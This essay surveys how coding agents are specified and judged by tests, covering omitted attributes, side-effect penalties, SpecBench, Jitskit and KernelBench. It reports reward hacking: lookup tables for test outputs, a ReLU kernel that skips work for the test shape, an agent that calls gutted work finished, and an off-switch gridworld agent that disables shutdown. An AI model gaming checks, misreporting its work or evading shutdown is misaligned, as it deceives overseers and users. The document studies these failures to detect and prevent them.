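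In pure optimisation no input is buggy, so C is false everywhere and P drops out. The remaining condition is f′(x) = f(x) for every x, or full equivalence, which is the strictest frame on results. The formula does not include the desired improvement. Kiro acknowledges that performance is hard to express as a testable property and says the best way to do so is an open question.

### What happens to omitted attributes

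All these methods require somebody to know in advance what could change. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) warns about omitted variables, and that warning applies when nobody has this knowledge.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this warning in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world s consists of L attributes, each with a lower bound, and the user's utility U rises with every attribute. Possible states must satisfy the constraint G(s) ≤ 0. Because G also rises with every attribute, lowering one attribute frees resources for raising another. The optimiser receives a proxy for U that rises with J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and does not depend on the rest. The optimiser improves the proxy continuously until it approaches the best possible value.

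If this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the process would not have finished.

That alone need not be a disaster, since the lower bound may be tolerable. The paper's main theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For any utility level u, however low, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, whichever attributes the proxy includes. This holds exactly when, for every u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that moving too far in any direction is either impossible or bad for the user. Diminishing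 returns are a typical reason the condition holds.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100. With starting values chosen here for illustration, and no attribute below zero, the arithmetic is:

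| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| Best proxy value | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Best proxy value with diversity and well-being fixed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Unrestricted optimisation raises the proxy from 8 to 14.1 and lowers utility from 18 to 14.1. The last row adds a frame condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, if the omitted attributes keep their starting values and the proxy weighs the others as the user would, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. They add that it is hard to avoid changing "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes". The user can instead keep revising the proxy, which also yields steady gains if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the user to react.

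How much of this carries over to code depends mainly on whether attributes compete. Stable sorting and low memory use do, but the wording of error messages can be preserved with almost no effect on other attributes. Many codebases also have room to improve without making anything else worse. Replacing a loop whose running time grows with the square of its input may be one such improvement, and losses begin when these run out. In the recommendation example, utility likewise rises at first and then falls.

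The other assumptions fit less well. A coding agent stops when its budget runs out or its user is satisfied, usually far from the best possible program. This is a reason to expect milder results from weak optimisers, but it applies less to strong ones. The model's attributes vary smoothly, but a null check is either present or absent, so a single edit can remove such a property entirely. Unlimited loss also requires an omitted attribute that can become bad enough to outweigh everything else, which might be true of leaked customer data but isn't true of untidy formatting.

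Testing an attribute also differs from including it in the proxy, because a test only sets a floor. The optimiser can gain by lowering the attribute to that floor, but loses by going further. The agent's 100-millisecond test for finding a common parent folder set a very low floor on speed.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem among works that propose limiting optimisation power. For code, this could mean stopping after the obvious improvements, which gives up some speed but doesn't require a list of attributes.

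### Penalties for side effects

Between 2018 and 2020 several researchers tried to do without the list. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and subtracted a penalty for disturbing the environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the form

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

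where d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, which costs little time, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable β the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by knocking over the vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

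An obvious choice for d is whether the agent can still return to the baseline. This fails because any irreversible act then earns the maximum penalty, and having broken one vase the agent may as well break a hundred. Relative reachability instead asks how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; s) be 1 if the world is already in state s, close to 1 if the agent can get there from x quickly, and 0 if it never can. With current state x and baseline b,

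d(x, b) = average over all states s of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

Breaking a second vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty grows.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which may be random. Q_i(s, a) is the best score on goal i that the agent could still achieve after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Then

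penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

The division keeps λ meaningful whatever the size of the scores. Random goals can work because damage tends to affect many goals. For example, breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase. In the experiments, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects.

The choice of baseline strongly affected the agents' behaviour. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent receives a penalty even for changes it did not cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry person, and agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. Another possible baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. In a test of this baseline, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a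 belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. The agent therefore collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, provided the comparison includes delayed effects, such as a vase breaking some steps after the agent puts it down.

Turner and colleagues penalise any change in what the agent could achieve, including increases, because of a test with an off switch. If the agent did nothing, it was shut down and could then achieve nothing. Disabling the switch increased its options compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on decreases alone did not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues found the same with a comparable baseline, but warned that penalising increases also hinders changes that people want.

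All of these experiments took place in gridworlds, simulated boards with a handful of squares and objects. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between all pairs of states, and noted that this exact measure is not feasible in anything more complex. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), the difficulty remains, because such measures require observing the state of the environment, and advanced agents work in settings that nobody can observe fully. The penalty weight, λ, also has to be set carefully. In Turner and colleagues' set-up, reaching the goal ended the episode and any chance of achieving the auxiliary goals, so the agent earned 1 − λ for success. When λ exceeded 1, the agent never reached the goal.

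A measure of lost options is also less useful for code, because a developer can undo almost any edit in a repository with one command. It would barely penalise the agent's faulty rate limiter, although it would penalise deleting a database that had no backup. The lesson about baselines applies better to code. If a tool compares the codebase with a snapshot from when the agent started, while colleagues continue to merge their own work, the agent could reduce its penalty by reverting their changes.

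Recent work keeps the idea but measures something easier. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller language models, and applies the method to agents that edit code. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. A penalty for such harm cut its rate among the "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall (70.5%, down from 77.5%). The results suggest that automatic feedback on which code had broken somebody else's tests can instead help agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

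Other researchers have returned to declaring effects. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that grant each tool call only the privileges it needs or block calls that are hard to reverse. It also describes recent arguments that a tool's interface should state its effects, much as a modifies clause does for a procedure.

### Choosing a default

Most instructions to coding agents don't specify whether the agent may change code they don't mention, but ACP's *Constraint System Specification* (2024) does. ACP is a draft scheme for marking code with instructions to AI tools. Developers can mark a file or function "frozen", so that the agent must not edit it, or "restricted", so that it must ask first. The agent may freely modify anything unmarked, a default the document calls "permissive by design". The marks are advisory, so an agent can ignore them. They also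 protect only the text of the code, not the behaviour users depend on. If a frozen function calls an unmarked one, an edit to the unmarked function can change what the frozen one returns.

The opposite default is to change nothing that the task does not require. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured how far agents are from this. They took 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, undid each block of changed code separately, and re-ran the task's tests, counting a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks from real projects, on average 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. Of the unneeded blocks they could probe, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by suppressing an error on nearby inputs.

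Human developers did no better by this measure, with about 14% unneeded. But the tests are crude because they miss behaviour that the developers wanted. When the researchers also counted a block as needed if undoing it changed behaviour in the same way as the developer's own patch did, the comparison reversed, with agents 4.5 percentage points worse than developers.

Goel and colleagues tried enforcing the conservative default afterwards by undoing every block that neither the agent's own tests nor the project's existing tests required. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and only 89% of the resulting patches still solved the task. Most of the wrongly removed code implemented behaviour that none of those tests exercised. Asking the agents to justify each edit broke fewer patches (1.8%) but found only 36% of the unneeded code. Simply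 asking for minimal changes barely helps, according to earlier work that Goel and colleagues cite.

Even an agent that obeys every instruction needs to know what counts as a change. Under a `modifies` clause, a change is a write to memory. Under Kiro's preservation property, it is a difference in results. A rewrite can satisfy both and still double peak memory use.

The conservative default therefore needs a list too, but it lists kinds of effect, such as returned values, errors, changes to arguments, files written and messages sent. A team can write that list once for a whole codebase, whereas a list of behaviours to keep has to grow with every function. But any kind of effect missing from the list is unprotected throughout the codebase. The team also has to grant exceptions for changes it wants, such as letting a database return rows in a different order.

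For most optimisation work, it seems better to keep the listed effects unchanged, let the optimiser alter time, memory and code structure, and have a person approve exceptions. Memory use should also stay unchanged when the program runs on a small device. This rule would have prohibited the rate limiter that let throttled clients back in, without anybody having to foresee that fault. Catching it would still require a check that simulates more than 1,024 active clients.

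## Test suites as the specification

In most codebases that check would be a test, because tests are usually the only part of the specification that a computer can run. If an agent's instruction is to keep the tests passing, the test suite is the specification in practice. A suite T pairs some inputs x₁, …, xₙ with expected results y₁, …, yₙ, and its admissible set is

A(T) = all programs p such that p(x₁) = y₁, …, p(xₙ) = yₙ

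A test suite specifies a function's output only for the inputs it tests. A function that reads one byte and returns yes or no has 256 possible inputs, so there are 2²⁵⁶ such functions. A hundred tests on different inputs leave 156 outputs unspecified, so about 9 × 10⁴⁶ functions pass, and only one of them is right on every input.

The extreme case is a program that stores the n expected results in a lookup table. It returns the stored result for a tested input and an arbitrary value, such as zero, for any other. It passes every test but, except by chance, gives wrong results for untested inputs.

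Testing works as well as it does because of how people write programs. Someone trying to write a sorting function will hardly ever produce one that sorts only the twenty lists in the tests, so passing all twenty is good evidence that it sorts other lists too. That evidence depends on the programmer having tried to sort. A search for any code that passes the tests gives no such assurance, because it could return a lookup table of the twenty answers. A search for speed will favour such a table, which needs only one lookup however long the original calculation took.

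### Repair by deletion

Automated program repair ran into this problem before language models could write useful code. GenProg, a well-known system, made random edits to a faulty program and built new versions from those that passed the most tests, until one passed them all. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches and found a correct one for only 2 of the 105 defects.

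Careless tests caused part of the trouble. Some checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, and ignored its output. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the suite's own inputs. Of the 110 patches that did give the right output on those inputs, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or leaving a function early. If a function crashes in one test and no other test depends on its result, deleting the code that crashes makes the whole suite pass. Some patches of this kind removed features that users wanted, and some opened new security holes.

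Qi, Long and colleagues then built a system called Kali that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for 3 defects, compared with GenProg's 2.

GenProg produced no patches when it was re-run with corrected tests and extra tests that exposed each of its earlier bad patches. The better tests ruled out the incorrect patches, but few correct ones were among the edits GenProg could try. A later system could try a wider range of edits, which included correct patches for 20 of the defects. GenProg could have generated only 3 of those patches. An AI agent can write almost any program, so better tests ought to help it more than they helped GenProg.

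### SpecBench

By 2026 agents were building whole systems from a description and a set of tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the resulting test scores could be trusted. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference implementation) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent receives a prose specification, a skeleton of the program and a suite of visible tests that it can run as it works. Each visible test covers one feature. Held-out tests then check whether the finished program handles those features in combination. In the database task, for instance, separate visible tests join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test does all of this in one query. The held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification, and the reference implementation passes both suites.

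If s_val is the share of visible tests that a program passes and s_test the share of held-out tests, the gap is

Δ = s_val − s_test

One of the databases passed all the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, so its Δ was 65 percentage points.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever model they used, but their scores on held-out tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference code. No gap was larger than 21 points below 10,000 lines, but some reached 100 points above 25,000 lines. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

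Zhao and colleagues explain the trend by the number of ways in which features can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950, far more than anyone tests one by one. But their own figures suggest a simpler cause as well:

| Size of reference code | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
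| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The large tasks have about as many visible tests as the small ones, so each test has to cover almost nine times as much code. Real projects usually add tests as they grow, so the 27-point figure may overstate how quickly the problem worsens in a project that keeps its tests up to date.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had smaller gaps on average, but no model eliminated the gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points when running Opus 4.6. More capable models have come out since, and if the trend holds, their gaps should be smaller.

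Longer search did not reliably help either. In these experiments, an outer program repeatedly asked the agent for a new version and chose which version to develop further, usually by its score on the visible tests. The typical gap never fell to zero, and the 90th-percentile gap often grew as the search went on. Each extra step can improve the program, but it can also produce a version that scores well without being better.

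In one run on the C compiler task, OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. In the same run, it also put the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a lookup table of 2,900 lines. The new "compiler" computed a hash of its input (a short code that identifies a text), looked up the matching output and produced a program that printed it. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search kept the table and dropped the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

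### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent has gamed the tests. This fits a broad definition of reward hacking that requires only a mismatch between score and purpose. But a positive Δ doesn't necessarily mean that the agent could have done better and took a shortcut.

An agent can have a large Δ without gaming the tests. Suppose that every feature works alone and that any two features work together with probability 0.9, independently of the other pairs. A held-out test that combines four features involves six pairs, so it passes with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If the visible tests check each feature alone, the agent would score 100% on them and about 53% on the held-out tests.

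Most of the gaps in SpecBench seem to come from inability rather than gaming. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the generated programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, features did not share the information they needed, or the program mishandled unusual cases. In the database with the 65-point gap, the code for grouping rows could not find columns added by the code for joining tables, which Zhao and colleagues accept was not deliberate. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which suggests inability because a weak model has no more reason to game a test than a strong one.

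An experiment that added tests of feature combinations to the visible suite helps to separate the two explanations. If an agent can combine features but has no incentive to, the added tests should close the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, where the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on closely connected code. It barely changed on several other tasks. Both explanations therefore apply, to degrees that vary by task.

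Δ can also make a useless program look good. A program that fails every test has a Δ of zero, and on the compiler task the runs with a Δ of zero had produced compilers that did not work. The held-out score is a better guide to whether anyone should use the program. The cause of a failure matters little to users, because the query fails either way, but it matters to whoever has to fix the process. Extra tests can help if the optimiser lacked an incentive to write correct code, but not if it lacked the ability.

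### Requirements that nobody stated

SpecBench's held-out tests check only what the specification requires. Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, looked at requirements that the instructions leave out. They took 49 small Python problems, wrote a full description of each, and then removed some of the requirements. The model received the shortened description and one stated test, and hidden tests checked the requirements it had not seen. The measure is

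intent violation rate = solutions that pass the stated test but fail a hidden one / solutions that pass the stated test

averaged over the problems. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 passed the stated test 94.3% of the time and had a violation rate of 54.5%. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the figures were 92.7% and 63.5%. With so few problems the uncertainty is large (40 to 68% for Sonnet, 50 to 77% for GPT-4.1), and the difference between the models may be chance.

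In one problem, the full description asked for the distinct values of a list in ascending order, and the shortened one dropped the order. The stated test used the list −2, 4, 4, 6, 6, which is already in order, so it could not reveal the omission. Every solution that passed it failed the hidden test. Another problem, on prime factors, also had a hidden requirement of ascending order, but every solution met it because the usual method finds the small factors first. On more than 90% of problems, a model's solutions either all violated the intent or all satisfied it. Haing and colleagues conclude that the violations are systematic. One simple explanation is that models write the most natural program for the description, whether or not it meets the hidden requirement.

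These rates depend largely on which problems were chosen and what was removed from them, so they don't measure carelessness. One hidden requirement was to sort a list in ascending order if its first and last elements add up to an odd number, and in descending order otherwise. Another was to reverse any text that contains no letters. No programmer, human or AI, could guess either requirement from the shortened description. *DevIntent* does show that a passing test gives hardly any information about requirements that are missing from both the test and the prompt.

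An agent optimising an existing program can at least find the odd sorting rule in the old code, but it then has to judge whether anyone needs the rule. If no test covers the rule, removing it makes the program shorter and possibly faster, and the suite still passes.

### Requirements stated but not tested

Writing a requirement down does not always protect it, because agents sometimes ignore written instructions. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists an incident in which an agent was told not to modify any existing code but changed core configuration files and left the system unable to start.

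The clearest experiment is Microsoft's *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), which asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a table component for web pages in a different programming framework. The instructions required a reusable library whose parts other applications could use. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour through a demonstration page, since a library does nothing until an application uses it. The agent ran 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5.

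In six runs the agent had no access to the tests, and each time it delivered a real but unfinished library that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other twelve it could run the suite, but saw only each test's name and whether it had passed. It used the suite in eleven of these and scored 221 or 222 every time. But in seven of the eleven, the agent had written at least one of four main functions, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the demonstration page, and the library's own version was either missing or unused. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling library code. In one of these seven runs, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code switched off, whereas the same change broke 12 of them in a run whose page used the library.

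Half of the twelve runs also included a prompt that described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". With that prompt, Claude kept the library intact, but GPT-5.5 failed to in both runs where it used the tests. In one run, GPT-5.5 produced a single 1,758-line file with no library, yet described the work as finished in its closing message. With one task and three runs per model in each condition, the experiment can't show how common this behaviour is, but it does show that a visible test can lead an agent to put less effort into a written requirement.

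Larger collections of tasks also show that code can pass its tests and still break a project's rules. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 303 repair tasks built around rules that reviewers had set in real projects, such as a requirement that the error for an unsupported data type name the type. The agent received both the bug report and the rule. Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the tests for the bug, but 221 of them, about a third, broke the rule. The share is probably lower in ordinary work, because the benchmark includes only tasks in which a natural fix can break the rule. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) found almost no statistical association between passing the tests and following a project's design rules. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), was at most 0.11.

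Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, found that agents were worse at getting a program's behaviour right when they also had to follow more structural rules. In each of 80 tasks, an agent built the same web service from scratch in a prescribed web framework. Tasks could also require a layered architecture, a particular database, and a particular library for exchanging data with it. The same 291 checks tested the service's behaviour in every task. Eight combinations of agent and model did reasonably well without these extra requirements, but the share of checks they passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points when all three applied.

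The agents mostly followed the rules, but their programs passed fewer tests. Giving a score of zero to every run that broke a rule changed no result by more than 2.7 points. The checks may have missed some violations, since merely importing the required library counted as using it. Most of the loss came from the databases, 19 points for PostgreSQL and 14 for SQLite, possibly because a program that keeps its data in memory avoids much of the work. In a further 20 tasks, agents had to restore a missing feature to an existing codebase that already followed such rules. Only GPT-5.2 solved more than half of them, and only with one of the two agent programs tried.

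These agents kept rules that nothing visible enforced, while Microsoft's did not. This may be because they could not run the behavioural checks while they worked, so they had no score to optimise. But "use PostgreSQL" is also an easier rule to follow than "make the parts reusable", and the two studies differ in too many ways to establish the reason.

An agent may meet a clearly stated and tested requirement in one run and fail it in another. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecPath*, gave agents the same final requirements either directly or through a conversation that repeated, split, replaced or cancelled some of them along the way. Average success was 78.8% for the direct version and 78.7% for the others. Yet of 100 cases in which an agent succeeded with the direct version, 35 included a failure on at least one of the four alternatives. Random variation between runs could produce most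 of these failures. An agent that fails one run in ten at random will fail at least one of four runs 34% of the time. Confusion over the revisions is also unlikely to explain the whole result, because simply repeating requirements led to more failures than replacing or cancelling them. Wu and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

### Held-out and generated tests

Held-out tests expose lookup tables, and they can also support a numerical guarantee. If the held-out inputs are a random sample of real use, the agent has learned nothing about them, and the program passes all n tests, then with 95% confidence it fails on fewer than about 3/n of real inputs. For 93 tests, the average in SpecBench, that is about 3%. A database that mishandled 3% of its queries would be unusable, so a convincing guarantee needs far more tests. People also tend to write held-out tests by hand, so the tests are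 a poor random sample of real use.

Held-out tests give less protection the more they are used. Whenever somebody picks the version with the best held-out score, or tells the agent which held-out tests failed, those tests begin to influence the search. In Microsoft's experiment, test names and pass/fail results were enough to do this, even though the agents never saw any test code.

Held-out tests can also miss the same faults as the visible ones. Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It passes the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 C programs for checking compilers. When Zhao and colleagues ran the compiler on SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as those with too many arguments in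 a function call or a "break" statement outside any loop. The torture suite checks that valid programs run correctly, so holding back half of it would not have exposed this fault. Zhao and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, EvilGenie, on which language models reading the code detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did.

Property-based tests replace the list of expected results with a general rule and a generator of random inputs, like the hundreds of random trees in Kiro's method. An agent can't store the answers, because the inputs don't exist until the test runs. This approach suits optimisation well because the old program f supplies the rule that the new program f′ must satisfy f′(x) = f(x) for each random x. Without a trustworthy old program, a test can compare outputs with each other. Wu and colleagues describe this technique, called metamorphic testing, as checking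 relations between transformed inputs and outputs. For example, renaming a variable in a C program should not change what the compiled program prints.

Random testing against a rule can miss a fault if the rule is too weak or if the generator doesn't produce an input that triggers the fault. An empty list, for example, satisfies a rule that only requires the output to be in order. If a fault affects a fraction q of the inputs the generator produces, n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A thousand tests will almost certainly expose a fault that affects one value in a hundred, but a million tests have only about a 0.02% chance of exposing a fault on a single 32-bit number. The fault in the rate limiter appeared only with more than 1,024 active clients, so a generator that never creates more than a hundred would miss it however long it ran. Programmers can aim the generator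 at boundaries and large sizes, but only at those they think of. Proof avoids this limit because it covers every input.

### Repairing the tests

The benchmarks that rank coding agents also rely on tests, and making those tests sound can take a lot of work. The original SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks from real projects, each with written instructions and hidden tests. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or discarded 480 of those tasks.

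In 141 of the defective tasks, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions never mentioned, so a correct program could fail. In one of them, an application's name had to appear as "Sample" to pass, while a reasonable reading of the instructions gave "Sample.app". In 34 others the tests were too weak. One suite would have accepted a new cache that never stored or found anything. Most of the remaining defects were in the grading software.

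Engineers rewrote the instructions to state each behaviour that a hidden test checks, and almost never changed the tests. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then wrote a program from the new text alone. The repair counted only if that program passed the hidden tests. Two automated reviews had flagged 200 tasks for this process, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on them, or about two hours per task. A company could check its own specifications in the same way, though few would pay to do this for a whole codebase.

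The new version also closes off ways to pass without solving the task. Before one revision, a leading model copied published fixes from the internet in 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those successes held up once the team blocked access to the site they came from. During a test, an agent's only outside connection is now to its own language model. The grading software applies each patch to a fresh copy of the project, so changes an agent made elsewhere on the machine no longer count. Forged files inside the patch would still pass this step, so Dan and colleagues check for them separately. They can't rule out that a model memorised a fix during training.

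Of the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4%, and the weakest of the eleven systems tested solves 87.2%. So when the instructions state everything that the hidden tests check, the best agents almost always deliver it. This result is compatible with the large gaps in SpecBench, where agents with older models built whole systems instead of changing existing ones. Conditions are less favourable for most agents at work, where nobody has compared the instructions with what users need.

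Teams can narrow the difference by turning written rules into checks. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that does this for the instruction files many projects now keep for AI agents. For instance, the file for Microsoft's editor VS Code forbids running the tests while the code has compilation errors, which a program can enforce. Rules such as "make the parts reusable" are harder to convert. A check for such a rule is another measure that an agent can satisfy without meeting its purpose, for example by importing a database library it never uses.

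*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) proposes adding rules one failure at a time. When an expert rejects a patch that passed every test, the team adds a new test that exposes the fault and records the rule the patch broke. For the rate limiter, the new test would throttle one client, activate 1,024 more and check that the first stays throttled. The recorded rule would be that the number of other clients must never lift a limit. Without that rule, a later agent could satisfy the test by raising the threshold to 2,048. Somebody still has to notice the first failure, and the project had already merged the rate limiter change by then.

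## Making code faster when tests judge correctness

Unlike an agent adding a feature, an agent told to make code faster can keep raising its score after every test passes, because passing programs are ranked by speed. It can do this by skipping a calculation, storing an answer and returning it again later, or writing code that works only for the inputs in the tests.

Each of these can also be good engineering. Caches speed up most large systems, and much legitimate optimisation means skipping work that nobody needs. But passing the tests doesn't show whether anything outside them needs the skipped work.

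Searching through many candidates makes the problem worse. A real improvement to well-tuned code might make it 1.5 times faster, while a program that skips the work can be hundreds of times faster, so a search that keeps the fastest passing candidate will select it whenever it appears. If one passing candidate in fifty skips the work, a search through fifty independent passing candidates has a 64% chance of including at least one that does.

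### A data store that did not store

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a system that uses AI agents to write key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The user fills in three "cards" describing the requirements, the hardware and the expected workload. The agents then design, write and test one version after another. After about twelve rounds without progress, the number of requests handled per second rose roughly sixfold.

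A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, found a random-number generator in the code for reading values. The benchmark, YCSB, produces each value from its key and a small seed by a fixed rule, and the agent had worked out the rule. Its store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and regenerated the value at every read. The returned bytes were correct, so the tests passed, and the whole workload fitted in memory because the store never held the values. The store would have been useless with real data, which follows no such rule.

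Liu and colleagues say the hack broke an unwritten requirement. It also broke the written requirement that a read return the last value written, since this store could do that only for values the benchmark generates. Their fix is to add hidden randomness to the test values, so that no program can regenerate them, and to test the store after restarts and under memory pressure.

Another sudden gain came from the way the store located its data. In a trace of requests from Meta's cache, the keys were closely packed whole numbers, so the agent used each key directly as a position in an array. Text keys or widely scattered numbers would collide, and the store would return wrong results without reporting an error. But a customer whose keys are closely packed whole numbers would want this design, so Liu and colleagues advise such a customer to say so on the workload card. The design is then a legitimate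 specialisation. Without that specification it is a hack, and the tests should scramble the keys.

They recommend describing the hardware and workload in as much detail as possible, because the agent can exploit each fact. The requirements should leave the design open but close the gaps that an agent could use to fake a gain. Those gaps are hard to find in advance. One specification gave a memory budget of 8 GB, and the first working store used all of it while idle, then ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation. Jitskit therefore includes an auditor, an agent that periodically reads the code and writes new tests for suspected hacks.

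The finished stores beat the best existing systems on all 18 specifications tried, by up to 4.6 times. Claude Code, with the same model, cards and number of rounds but none of Jitskit's special agents, produced hacks on several specifications. One hack cut values to a fixed length, and another moved part of the work into an untimed phase. Claude Code lacked Jitskit's planner and critic as well as its auditor, so the comparison doesn't show how much the auditor contributed.

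### GPU kernels

Most of the evidence on faked speedups comes from GPU kernels. A GPU is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once, and a GPU kernel is a small program that runs on it, for example to multiply two matrices. It is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system or a proof checker. AI systems need fast kernels. The reference implementation is usually a few lines of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. KernelBench, the best-known benchmark, has 250 tasks that each ask for a faster version of such a reference.

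The usual acceptance check runs the new kernel on a few random inputs of the same fixed dimensions and compares the results with PyTorch's to within a tolerance. Requiring exact equality would reject good kernels, because GPUs add many numbers in parallel, in an order that differs between kernels, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1.

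A tolerance can also be far too loose. A common KernelBench setting allows an error of 0.01 plus 1% of the correct value. Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. For 1,000 similar numbers, each probability is about 0.001, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass.

Test inputs can also make a shortcut look correct. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. KernelBench draws its test inputs from between 0 and 1, so ReLU doesn't change them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *KernelBench-Verified* that GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned the input unchanged whenever it had the shape used in the test. The benchmark recorded this as a 374-fold speedup.

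KernelBench-Verified adds hidden tests that multiply the standard inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negated inputs caught the ReLU kernel and most of the other failures. Zhang and colleagues leave the input shapes unchanged because tuning a kernel to one known shape is normal practice. Tests on other shapes would have missed the ReLU shortcut anyway, since that kernel does the full calculation for those shapes.

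Under the new evaluation, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower on average than PyTorch. Most of that drop came not from hacks but from the old comparison, which ran PyTorch without a fast matrix-multiplication mode that users can switch on with one line. Correcting this alone affected 21.2% of the problems, the hidden tests alone affected 11.6%, and both affected another 2.4%. Of the 453 kernels from seven models that still beat PyTorch, two AI judges both flagged six as hacks, and a manual review confirmed four.

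### More than correct outputs

A kernel can return correct results without being what the user asked for. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, set out three obligations:

- the outputs match the reference on valid inputs, within a justified tolerance
- if the task calls for a custom kernel, no forbidden library does the core work
- the reported time covers all the work that produced the output

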